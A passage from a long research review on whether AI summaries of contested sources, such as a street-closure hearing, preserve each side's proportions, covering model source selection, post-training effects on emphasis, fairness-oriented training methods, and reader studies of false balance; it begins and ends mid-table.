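| Distance from the collection's split, whole summary | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

A summary that cited the two sides 81 to 19 would score 0.209 for distance from an even split, and one that cited them about 69 to 31 would score 0.070. Most of the improvement in the whole summary came from handling the documents one at a time, which the simpler method also does. The panel made more of a difference within paragraphs, where the simpler method often cited one side almost exclusively.

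Readers rated the MoDS summaries of the Debatepedia collections as more balanced than those from a single prompt, with averages of 4.03 and 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the two about equally readable. The moderator mattered less than the separate speakers. When Balepur and colleagues let every speaker respond to every topic, the outline covered slightly more documents but contained fewer points from each.

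The main experiments behind these results all used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may need the panel less. In the parliamentary study, for example, GPT-5 had a much weaker order effect than the other models, even when it received the whole debate at once. A council should therefore compare a single prompt with a speech-by-speech method on its own transcripts before paying for the additional model calls.

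Neither method guarantees that a summary will keep the proportions of its source. The panel gives every document a chance to contribute, but the last step still relies on a model to turn an outline into a short text. The stance labels in the outline were also wrong about 20% of the time.

### Sources that a model finds itself

When a model searches for its own sources, its summary can match them perfectly and still give a skewed account of the subject. The scores in the table above would not show this, because they measure only how closely the summary matches the documents the model received.

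Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied how models select sources, using news articles from 2024 labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. The models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than traditional search programs, which rank pages by how well their words or meaning match a query. In controlled experiments, the preference was for outlets with a left-leaning reputation rather than for left-leaning content. The models could identify an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name but struggled to do so from the text of an article.

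A developer could test a search tool by hiding the names of outlets and checking whether its choices change. Hiding them permanently would be harder to justify, because a name also helps a model judge whether an outlet is reliable. Traditional search programs are not a neutral standard, so differences between their choices and the models' do not by themselves show bias. Under the principle of due weight, a preference for certain outlets would be acceptable if those outlets were more accurate.

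More recent evidence shows that models also differ greatly in the sources they use. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the searches and citations behind them. When two models received the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

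About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude rarely cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. Each model cited a different news outlet most often: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

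The models already differed in what they chose to look up. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and hardly searched for polls. So two voters who asked the same question could get faithful summaries of very different material, one mostly about who was ahead and the other about what the candidates wanted to do. These figures do not show that any model favoured a party.

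A list of citations would only partly reveal the difference, because it shows which sources a model used but not what it never searched for. If the model also listed its searches, a voter could see that it had not looked up the candidates' positions and ask it to do so.

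## Whether post-training changes what is emphasized

Most experiments on debates and news test finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made a summary uneven. This limit also applies to the experiment that found a party effect in summaries of European Parliament debates, and to developers' tests of even-handedness.

Whether post-training changes emphasis matters most for a model that corrects imbalances. To decide that the street-closure hearing gave the opponents too little room, a model needs some idea of how much they should have had, and that idea comes from training, not the transcript. If post-training has shifted it, the model may turn a fair account into an unfair one. A model that keeps the source's proportions depends less on training, because it can count the speakers, but it still has to choose which of their points to include.

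### From a small preference to a fixed habit

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, the *reward*. Developers then train the main model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard objective. For a single prompt, training looks for the model that maximizes

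average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured how far a summary's split was from a target. Here it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer *y* by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

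new probability of *y* ∝ base probability of *y* × exp(β × reward of *y*)

If answer A earns Δ more reward than answer B, training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(βΔ).

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two summaries of the hearing. Summary A opens with the supporters and summary B with the opponents. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer A. A common formula for turning preferences into rewards then gives A a reward ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher than B's.

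| β | Odds of A over B | Share of summaries that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 20, B, which the 45 raters preferred, would appear in only 2% of summaries. Even if the base model had written A only a fifth of the time, the trained model would write it 93% of the time at this β.

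The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. It also describes which answer a model gives, not how much space that answer gives each side. If the raters had slightly preferred a summary that kept both sides in proportion, the same process would have made nearly every summary proportional. The result depends on what raters reward. Raters who haven't read the transcript can reward clear writing, but they can't tell whether a summary kept the transcript's proportions.

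### Climate solutions before and after post-training

The clearest evidence that post-training changes emphasis comes from questions that models answer without any source. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared base and post-trained models from eight open families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They wrote 64 versions of a request to describe, in a sentence, the best or most promising solution to climate change, and collected 50 answers per version from each model. A language model extracted the key terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics. The sorting was 89% accurate in a manual check.

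Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy and energy efficiency much more often than base models did. They mentioned alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy less often. One answer from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 stressed that "climate change is also a social and economic justice problem". The post-trained version recommended switching rapidly to renewable energy and using carbon capture.

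For renewable energy, the gap between the small base models and the large post-trained ones was 3.8 on a log-odds scale. Peter and colleagues convert this to exp(3.8), or about 44.7, and describe the topic as that many times more likely to appear. But 44.7 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the probability that an answer mentions the topic divided by the probability that it doesn't. The change in probability depends on the starting point:

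| Share of base answers that mention a topic | Share after the odds rise 44.7 times | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 24 times |
| 20% | 92% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 98% | 2 times |

The change is large in any of these cases, but it isn't purely an effect of post-training, because the comparison also moves from a small model to a large one.

The researchers found a similar narrowing for homelessness and poverty. The post-trained models promoted job retraining and universal basic income, and rarely mentioned pension reform or changes to the rules for landlords. Universal basic income would be a major political change, so the models weren't simply avoiding political proposals. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. Cheaper versions of leading commercial models, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open post-trained models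 did. Asking the commercial models to brainstorm first made their answers somewhat less extreme, but the answers still seldom mentioned alternative economic systems.

Part of the narrowing may come from post-trained models following instructions better. When someone asks for the best concrete solution in one sentence, a base model that replies with a reflection on justice may not have followed the request. A summarizer also has a document to work from, which these models did not. If most speakers at a hearing on climate policy called for a new economic system, a model might report their view accurately even if it never proposes such a system itself. Peter and colleagues did not test models with retrieved documents, though they argue that a model's own tendencies can persist when it has such documents.

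Post-training also seems to make models less willing to take a position. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' political stances using politicians' social media posts. Between the base and post-trained versions, the share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11% for a Llama model, and from 5% to 16% for a Qwen model. Developers probably wanted this in an assistant, but in a summary the same tendency could make a speaker who took a side sound more neutral than they were.

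### Training on one side of a dispute

A model that prefers one view can still summarize the opposing view if it understands it. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to prefer one side also damages that ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one value in each of six opposing pairs, then tested them on new questions.

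The models trained on demonstrations soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, subjects the training had left out. With more training, they gave the trained side's answer even when instructed to answer from the other side. Their ability to argue the other side lasted longer when they could answer in their own words, but it also declined. Training on preferences and rewards had similar effects, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model made these effects worse.

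A model that fails to voice a view may be refusing, or it may have lost the ability to work out what the view implies. To test this, the researchers described one side's principle and asked the model only to identify the answer that matched it. This ability declined at nearly the same rate as the ability to voice the view, and few of the failures were refusals. The researchers then took the most heavily trained Llama models, which had almost completely lost both abilities, and trained them briefly on identification alone. Both abilities rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

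The loss of recognition is the more worrying result for summaries, because a model that can't tell which side an argument supports can't divide space fairly or write an accurate flag. But the test was harder in one respect than most hearings, where speakers usually say whether they support the proposal. The researchers also made the training one-sided on purpose and don't claim it resembles commercial training, which combines many aims. The experiment shows that a developer could cause this damage and that testing only a model's default answers would not reveal it.

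### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released versions from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these versions in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find out when a model's answers become more alike. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including three summarization tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

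Olmo 3 has a "Think" line, which reasons before answering, and an "Instruct" line, which answers directly. Both went through the same three stages with different data. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | −62% | −38% |
| Preferences | −4% | −23% |
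| Rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity at the first stage, when it learned from worked examples by only two other models. The Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources and lost more at the preference stage. Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not restore the diversity. Versions that skipped the first two stages and trained only on rewards kept 93% of their diversity on average, though they were much less accurate at mathematics. Training data therefore seems to matter as much as training method.

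A drop in diversity can come with better output. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the drop came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Summaries improved too. On two collections of news articles, an AI judge preferred the base model's summaries in 26% to 48% of comparisons and the final models' summaries in 83% to 95%.

The diversity measure doesn't show how much space each side gets, which is the most important fact about a summary of a contested source. A model that gave the hearing's supporters 70% of the space in all 16 summaries would have low diversity, and so would a model that left the opponents out of all 16. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappear. Their results do suggest that post-training makes any lean more consistent, so errors are less likely to cancel out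 across many summaries.

### Tone and framing

In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, first on demonstrations and then on preferences. They report that the summaries drifted towards a neutral tone. Their main measure, how much sentiment scores vary within a text, fell from 0.72 in the sources to 0.54 in the summaries for English, and from 0.64 to 0.40 for Hungarian.

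Those figures don't isolate the effect of preference training. A summary has fewer sentences than its source, so its tone has less room to vary regardless of training. The Hungarian texts were also machine translations, which may have changed the tone. A better comparison is between the models before and after preference training, where the measure fell from 0.210 to 0.121 with one method and to 0.138 with another. But these numbers are far lower than the others, and the paper doesn't explain why. The starting model had also already learned from demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't cover base models.

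The proposed cause fits the results badly. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the neutral tone to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, because a stronger penalty went with a more neutral tone. They say they followed the standard procedure, in which the starting point is the model trained on demonstrations. But that model's summaries were the least neutral in their results, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more of the emotional tone. Preference training may well make summaries more neutral, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does, and even weaker evidence of why. The experiment also measures emotion rather than how much space each side gets. A summary could tone down the angry opponents of the street closure and still give them their full share of the space.

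In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked at interpretation instead of tone. They count a summary as framed if it presents events through a recognizable lens, for example by assigning blame. In one case, the human summary of a BBC article listed the meats that a study had found in South African burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described a growing scandal. Three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 one-sentence summaries from 27 systems, and experts checked 320 of them.

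Human writers framed about 53% of summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science, and many of the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded both figures. Models trained on the BBC's own summaries framed less often than the same models without that training, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. This suggests that models pick up habits of emphasis from their training examples, in this case the restrained style of BBC summaries.

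The percentages are approximate. To match the experts' judgements, the researchers counted each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163, so no system could score below 16% or above 78%. This correction assumes that the labelling models made the same errors with every system. The systems are old. A framed summary could favour any side or none.

### Tweets with a known split

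*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers gave nine small models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families sets of 20 political tweets in which 25%, 50% or 75% leaned left. They tested each model as released and again after training it on examples of tweet summaries. A program classified each statement in the summaries as left or right. The score is the left's share of the source minus its share of the summary, so zero means that the summary kept the source's proportions.

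The scores can be turned back into shares. These are for the smaller BART model:

| Left-leaning share of the source | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, model as released | 63% | 53% | 48% |
| Summary, after training the whole model | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Summary, after training a small added part | 76% | 55% | 36% |

Two different faults are visible here, and a small extension of the earlier formula for flattened splits can separate them. If *q* is the left's share of the source, its share of the summary is roughly

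½ + *ℓ* + *c*(*q* − ½)

where *c* measures how closely the summary follows the source and *ℓ* is a constant lean. A proportional summarizer has *c* = 1 and *ℓ* = 0. The released model has a *c* of about 0.3 and a lean of 4 percentage points to the left, so its summaries hardly reflected the source at all. Training the whole model left *c* at 0.3 but raised the lean to 28 points. Training only a small added part raised *c* to 0.8 and kept the lean at 6.

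The same model could become much more partisan or much more faithful, depending on how the researchers trained it. Training the whole model moved summaries of evenly split tweets further left in eight of the nine models. Training only a small part of the model was often better, but for the smallest T5 model it produced a stronger lean than training the whole model did.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are tiny by current standards and the training used only demonstrations, not preferences or rewards. The program that classified the summaries was 92% accurate on tweets, but the researchers don't report its accuracy on the summaries. They also gave any statement about "the minority" half the weight of other statements, however large the minority was.

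### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a recent base model with its post-trained versions on sources whose proportions are known. The studies of climate solutions and cultural values compare training stages, but they don't use sources. Most of the studies of debates and news do use sources but don't make that comparison.

Olmo 3 would make the experiment possible. A researcher could write a set of hearings in which one side's share of the speakers ranges from 10% to 90%, with arguments of similar length and quality on both sides. Each hearing would need a second version with the sides swapped, so that a preference for one side would not look like a preference for the majority. Every version of the model, from the base model to the final one, would summarize each hearing many times. The researcher could then estimate *c* and *ℓ* for each stage, first with speakers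 as the unit and then with arguments.

The hardest part would be getting usable summaries from the base model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions. The usual solution is to show it a few example documents with their summaries and let it continue the pattern. But if every example summary splits its space evenly, the model would learn to do the same. The examples would have to come from subjects without sides, such as weather reports, and every later version of the model would need to be given the same ones. People should also check a sample of the summaries, because a base model may drift off topic and a scoring program could score that as balanced.

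Post-training could easily have mixed effects. It teaches a model to follow instructions and attend to the document it receives, which should raise *c*. It also passes on the tastes of raters and the habits of other models, which could increase *ℓ*. A finding that the final model was more faithful overall could then hide a lean it had acquired, which would matter most when a user asked the model to correct an imbalance.

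### Training towards a chosen balance

Developers don't have to leave the balance to chance. Researchers have trained models towards specific targets, which differ from one another as much as the rules for dividing space do:

| Method | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| Polarity calibration | A summary whose average stance matches the source's |
| FairPO | Equal coverage of each side's documents |
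| Reranking with preference tuning | Including all of one named side's main points and inventing none |
| Stance-distribution matching | A mix of stances, across many answers, that the developer chose |

Polarity calibration comes closest to keeping the source's proportions. In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) noticed that summaries of product reviews tended to exaggerate the majority's view. They trained a small model with rewards for keeping the summary's average stance close to the source's, preserving content, and writing fluently. On political news, where stance runs from 0 for liberal to 1 for conservative, training reduced the average gap between summary and source from 0.161 to 0.139. The gap was 0.152 for summaries written by people and 0.213 for GPT-4's. Training barely changed the summaries' word overlap with human ones.

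However, summaries with different content can have the same average. If supporters count as 1 and opponents as 0, the hearing's average by speakers is 0.7. A summary made up entirely of mild approval could also average 0.7 without mentioning any objections. The reward for preserving content discourages this but does not rule it out.

FairPO uses equal coverage, which measures how well a summary reflects the documents on each side. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained three open models on pairs of better and worse summaries. To make each pair, a model first summarizes a set of documents, and a program works out which side the summary covers best and which it covers worst. The model then writes two more summaries, one after removing some of the best-covered side's documents and one after removing some of the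 worst-covered side's. Each removal takes out about a tenth of the documents. Of the three summaries, the one with the fairest coverage becomes the good example for the full set, and the least fair becomes the bad one.

The training also tracks which side the model has neglected overall. It gives more weight to good examples that favour that side and to bad examples that neglect it further. This second step seems to explain much of the benefit. The measure of consistent lean across many summaries fell by 62% to 73%, depending on the model, while unfairness within individual summaries fell by only 12% to 21%. A council that reads one summary would notice less improvement than a company that publishes thousands. In a small test, people judged FairPO's summaries fairer than those from ordinary preference training in 18 of 30 pairs and less fair in 9.

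Ri and colleagues had a narrower aim, the accurate summary of one side's opinion articles. In *reranking*, a model writes nine summaries, a second model scores each for coverage and faithfulness, and the program keeps the best. The researchers also used the high- and low-scoring summaries as preference pairs to train the first model. People then counted the main points in the results:

| Average per summary | Simple prompt | Reranking | Reranking and training |
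|---|---|---|---|
| Main points included | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Main points omitted | 3.06 | 2.88 | 2.50 |
| Unsupported points | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Even the best version left out more than half of the points. A developer could also use the method to summarize the supporters' case and the opponents' case separately, but would still have to choose how much space to give each side.

In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the reward formula, for departing from a mix of views that the developer specifies. In theory, the result is a compromise between that mix and the one that reward alone would produce. If *p* is a view's share under reward alone and *t* its share in the target, its new share is proportional to

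*p*^(1−*a*) × *t*^*a*

where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the second penalty. Suppose reward alone would favour the supporters in 98% of answers and the target is 70%. At *a* = 0.5, the model would favour them in 91% of answers, and at *a* = 0.9 in 76%. The researchers tried a practical version in two settings with a small Llama model, and in both it moved the mix of views closer to the target.

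The target is a poor fit for summaries because it applies to many answers together. As with the measure of consistent lean, a model could score well even if every summary misrepresented the hearing. The developer also fixes the target in advance, but a proportional summary needs a different split for each source.

Post-trained models may also be bad at producing a mix of answers on purpose. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' answers over many attempts were from a stated target mix, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance was 0.24 for the base model and 0.32 after training on demonstrations. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers exaggerated the effect of that training by a quarter. A model that puts both sides into every summary avoids the problem,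 because it doesn't have to vary its answers at random.

None of these methods trains a model to weigh evidence. Applied to the hearing, each would count the false claim about injuries as one more argument against the closure, and FairPO or reranking could reward a summary for including it.

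## What readers take from a summary

A council member who reads a summary of the street-closure hearing could form wrong beliefs about who spoke, what they argued or whether the street is safe. Automatic scores can't show which of these mistakes she would make, because they only compare one text with another. Psychologists and media researchers have tested readers directly, though mostly with news articles and broadcasts.

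### False balance and readers' beliefs

Critics of climate coverage counted balanced articles, but a count doesn't show whether anyone was misled. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how balance affects readers, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 undergraduates each read one of four articles: one with claims for and against the link, one with only claims for it, one with only claims against it, or one on an unrelated subject. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

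Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, examined why certainty fell, using the same four kinds of article with 327 people. The balanced article made readers more likely to think medical experts were divided, and this belief statistically accounted for their lower certainty about the facts.

The effect is modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) drew on the study of undergraduates when they planned the experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, and looked for an effect of *d* = 0.34. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

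### Telling readers how experts divide

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether a count of experts on each side corrects the impression false balance gives of how experts divide. The conditions were nearly ideal for the count to work. All participants saw an exact table of how many experts took each position. Half also saw one comment from each side, and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

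In one experiment, 393 Americans judged how far a panel of economists agreed on a single statement. On carbon taxes, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed, while on the minimum wage the split was 38% to 36%. Participants who read two comments as well as a table of the panel's responses saw less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Putting the table before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement participants saw.

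Three experiments with film reviews gave similar results, with effects between *d* = 0.29 and 0.59. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each review excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. Measured in points, the distortion could be tiny. In the first of these experiments, the average gap between scores for well-reviewed and mediocre films was 35.4 points out of 100 with the table alone and 34.3 with the excerpts added.

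The comments and table in Koehler's experiments resemble a summary that gives each side equal room and states how many people hold each view. The result shows that stating the count doesn't fully cancel the impression left by the even split. But every participant saw the table, so the experiments can't show how much the count helped.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The usual published estimate is 97%.

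| What participants read first | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| A balanced news article | 63.5% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| A warning about false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| The figure and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The figure raised the answer by almost 23 points, and the warning raised it by 6.5. Adding the warning to the figure did not raise it further. However, the figure had no clear effect on whether participants themselves accepted that humans are warming the climate. A count can therefore correct a reader's understanding of a debate without changing her view of the subject, and a summary of a debate should do the same.

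A count also seems to work at the end of a text. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments in which people read arguments against the consensus on climate change. The arguments made people think experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside them, and whether or not the person making them was an expert. This did not happen when participants then read a statement about the weight of evidence. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the researchers think such statements could let journalists report fringe views without making settled ideas look controversial.

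A count of residents who support a street closure is weaker evidence of its effects than a count of traffic engineers who support it. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) varied a blog post about climate change and the comments under it, and found that readers' beliefs depended partly on how widely other readers seemed to share the post's opinion. A council member told that 14 of 20 speakers supported the closure might similarly take that as evidence that the closure would make the air cleaner. The count is still worth reporting, but the summary should make clear that the speakers were residents who came to a hearing.

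### More speakers or a warning

Schmid and colleagues came closest to comparing the effect of proportions with the effect of a flag. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly students in Germany, watched a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. The panel had either three guests on each side or five defenders of vaccination and one opponent. In the two later experiments, half the participants first read a general explanation of false balance, which did not say whether the coming debate was an example.

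The debate made people less willing to get vaccinated, and having five defenders instead of three did not detectably reduce this effect. The warning reduced it slightly, accounting for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how much participants' intention to get vaccinated changed, once other factors were set aside.

This is weaker evidence against proportional summaries than it looks. In the first two experiments, only one guest on each side spoke, whatever the size of the panel. In the third, everyone spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among more people. The majority had more speakers but no more space, whereas a proportional summary gives the larger side more words. Koehler suggested showing experts' comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side, which would be a better test.

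Replying to the false claims had a larger effect than the warning. In some versions of the debate, a defender of vaccination answered the opponent's arguments, and these replies accounted for about 8% to 13% of the variation in the same measure. For the hearing, this suggests that a note giving the city's injury counts would work better than a general caution that speakers may be wrong.

### How each side judges the same text

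Readers' ratings of balance can mislead, because people with strong opinions on opposing sides judge the same coverage differently. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same television reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side and would turn neutral viewers against it. Viewers who knew more about the events saw more bias.

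The researchers identified two causes. Viewers disagreed about what fair coverage would look like, because each group thought the facts favoured its side. Each group also recalled more negative references to its own side than positive ones. A more careful summary could not resolve the disagreement about fairness, and might not correct the difference in what people remember.

This is a problem for any standard based on both sides' approval, including maximum equal approval. Suppose an accurate summary of the hearing wins approval from 75% of the closure's supporters, who mostly have mild views, and 55% of its opponents, who feel strongly. To close the gap, a model would have to give the opponents more space or kinder wording until their approval rose or the supporters' fell. Whichever side was harder to please would then get better treatment, and a campaign group could get more space in the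 summary by telling its members to object.

The balanced answers in the survey by Stray and colleagues received nearly equal approval on average, so the effect may often be small. The setting also matters. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther and Schmitt (2004) gave the same text to people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food, presenting it as either a news article or a student's essay. Readers saw hostile bias in the article but not in the essay, perhaps because an article reaches more people. A summary published by a council may therefore draw more complaints than the same summary in a private chat.

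A complaint of slant is stronger evidence when it comes from the side the slant favors. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) reports a survey in which about 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. The hostile media effect can't easily explain the Democrats' ratings, since it would lead them to see a lean to the right. The survey covered answers to questions, though, not summaries.

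### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to write statements that a small group will approve of. Each member writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election uses those rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

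Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The researchers also used a program to compare the meaning of the statements with that of participants' opinions, to see whose views the statements reflected. Successful statements respected the majority's position but also included points from dissenters.

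That is encouraging for anyone worried that a model will drop the minority's views. But the system looks for wording that a group can endorse, while a summary should also report where people still disagree. A high rating also doesn't show that a statement is complete. A member can tell whether it includes her own opinion, but she can't tell whether it leaves out someone else's unless she has read that person's contribution. The participants' views also moved closer together during mediation. That is a success for a mediator, but a council would not want the summary of a hearing to produce agreement that the hearing itself did not.

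### Decisions based on AI summaries

A summary can also change what people do. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and used another model to label each source and summary positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in about 22% of cases. A later version with more models, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reported about 26% and added a test with readers.

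In one test, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* That is a gap of 32 percentage points, so people were about 62% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary, though both the university and the paper describe them as 32% more likely to buy.

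The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. Such reversals were rare in the earlier version, at 1.4% to 2.2% of product summaries, depending on the model. Between 6% and 21% went from positive to neutral, so an ordinary summary might well have made people less keen to buy. The experiment shows that a large change of tone can affect choices, but not how often summaries have this effect.

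In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to test what happens when a summary leaves out one side. Working with an online car marketplace in Asia, they randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see a summary of reviews with strengths and weaknesses, a summary with only strengths, or no summary (the control group). The summaries carried a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human editor, or no label.

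| Summary | Requested a dealer consultation | Bought the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 0.09% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 0.05% |

Without a label, removing every weakness slightly raised consultation requests and had no clear effect on purchases. Adding the AI label to the two-sided summary changed behaviour more than removing the weaknesses did. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously because they assumed an AI had gone through all the reviews systematically. The study did not test that explanation directly, and the purchase figures rest on small numbers (38 with the AI label and 70 without a label). Still, anyone who compares summaries should put the same label on all of them.

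Evidence about political summaries is thinner. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that interacting with biased models affected people's political decisions, and that the effect was slightly weaker among people who knew more about AI. A more closely related project at UCLA examines how models' summaries change the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and surveys readers to see whether this alters their perception of antisemitism and Islamophobia. The project's published abstract describes the design but gives no results.

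### Claims without a flag

A warning on one claim can change how readers judge the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings made people somewhat more sceptical of those headlines, but they also judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

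The same thing happened when 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines would consider sharing 16% of those with a warning and 36% of those without one.

Readers who reason this way are not being foolish. If a share *t* of all claims is true, and a model flags a share *c* of the false ones and none of the true ones, then the probability that an unflagged claim is true is

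*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose three quarters of the claims at a hearing are true. If the model flags 80% of the false ones, an unflagged claim has a 94% chance of being true. If it flags only 20%, the chance is 79%. A reader who thinks the model checks thoroughly when it does not will trust the unflagged claims too much.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified stopped unlabeled false headlines from gaining credibility, probably because people could see that a missing label meant nobody had checked. A summary of the hearing could do the same by listing the claims that the model checked and found accurate, along with those it could not check. That would take more space than a note on the injury claim alone, but it would give readers a better idea of what it means when a claim has no note.

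### A trial of three summaries

None of these experiments compares what different readers know after reading proportional, equal-room and flagged summaries of the same source. Most of the research on false balance concerns questions with a strong expert consensus, where an even split does the most harm. It offers little evidence about disputes over values.

A trial could use several invented hearings on different local issues, each with a known number of speakers, a known set of arguments and two false claims, one from each side. Half the hearings should have a majority in favour and half a majority against. Researchers would randomly assign readers to one of the three summaries or to the full transcript. Results from the transcript readers would show how much a careful reader could learn from the source. The plain summaries should be as long as the flagged one, including its notes, so that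 differences in length don't affect the results.

Within each summary group, half the readers should also see a sentence with the exact count of speakers. Otherwise the flagged version could do better just because it gives a number that the others could easily have included. The comparison would also show whether how the summary divides its space still matters once readers know the count.

The flagged summary should correct only one of the two false claims, with each side's claim flagged equally often. The researchers could then see whether readers put more trust in the other. For the street closure, the questions might be:

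| What the trial measures | Question for readers |
|---|---|
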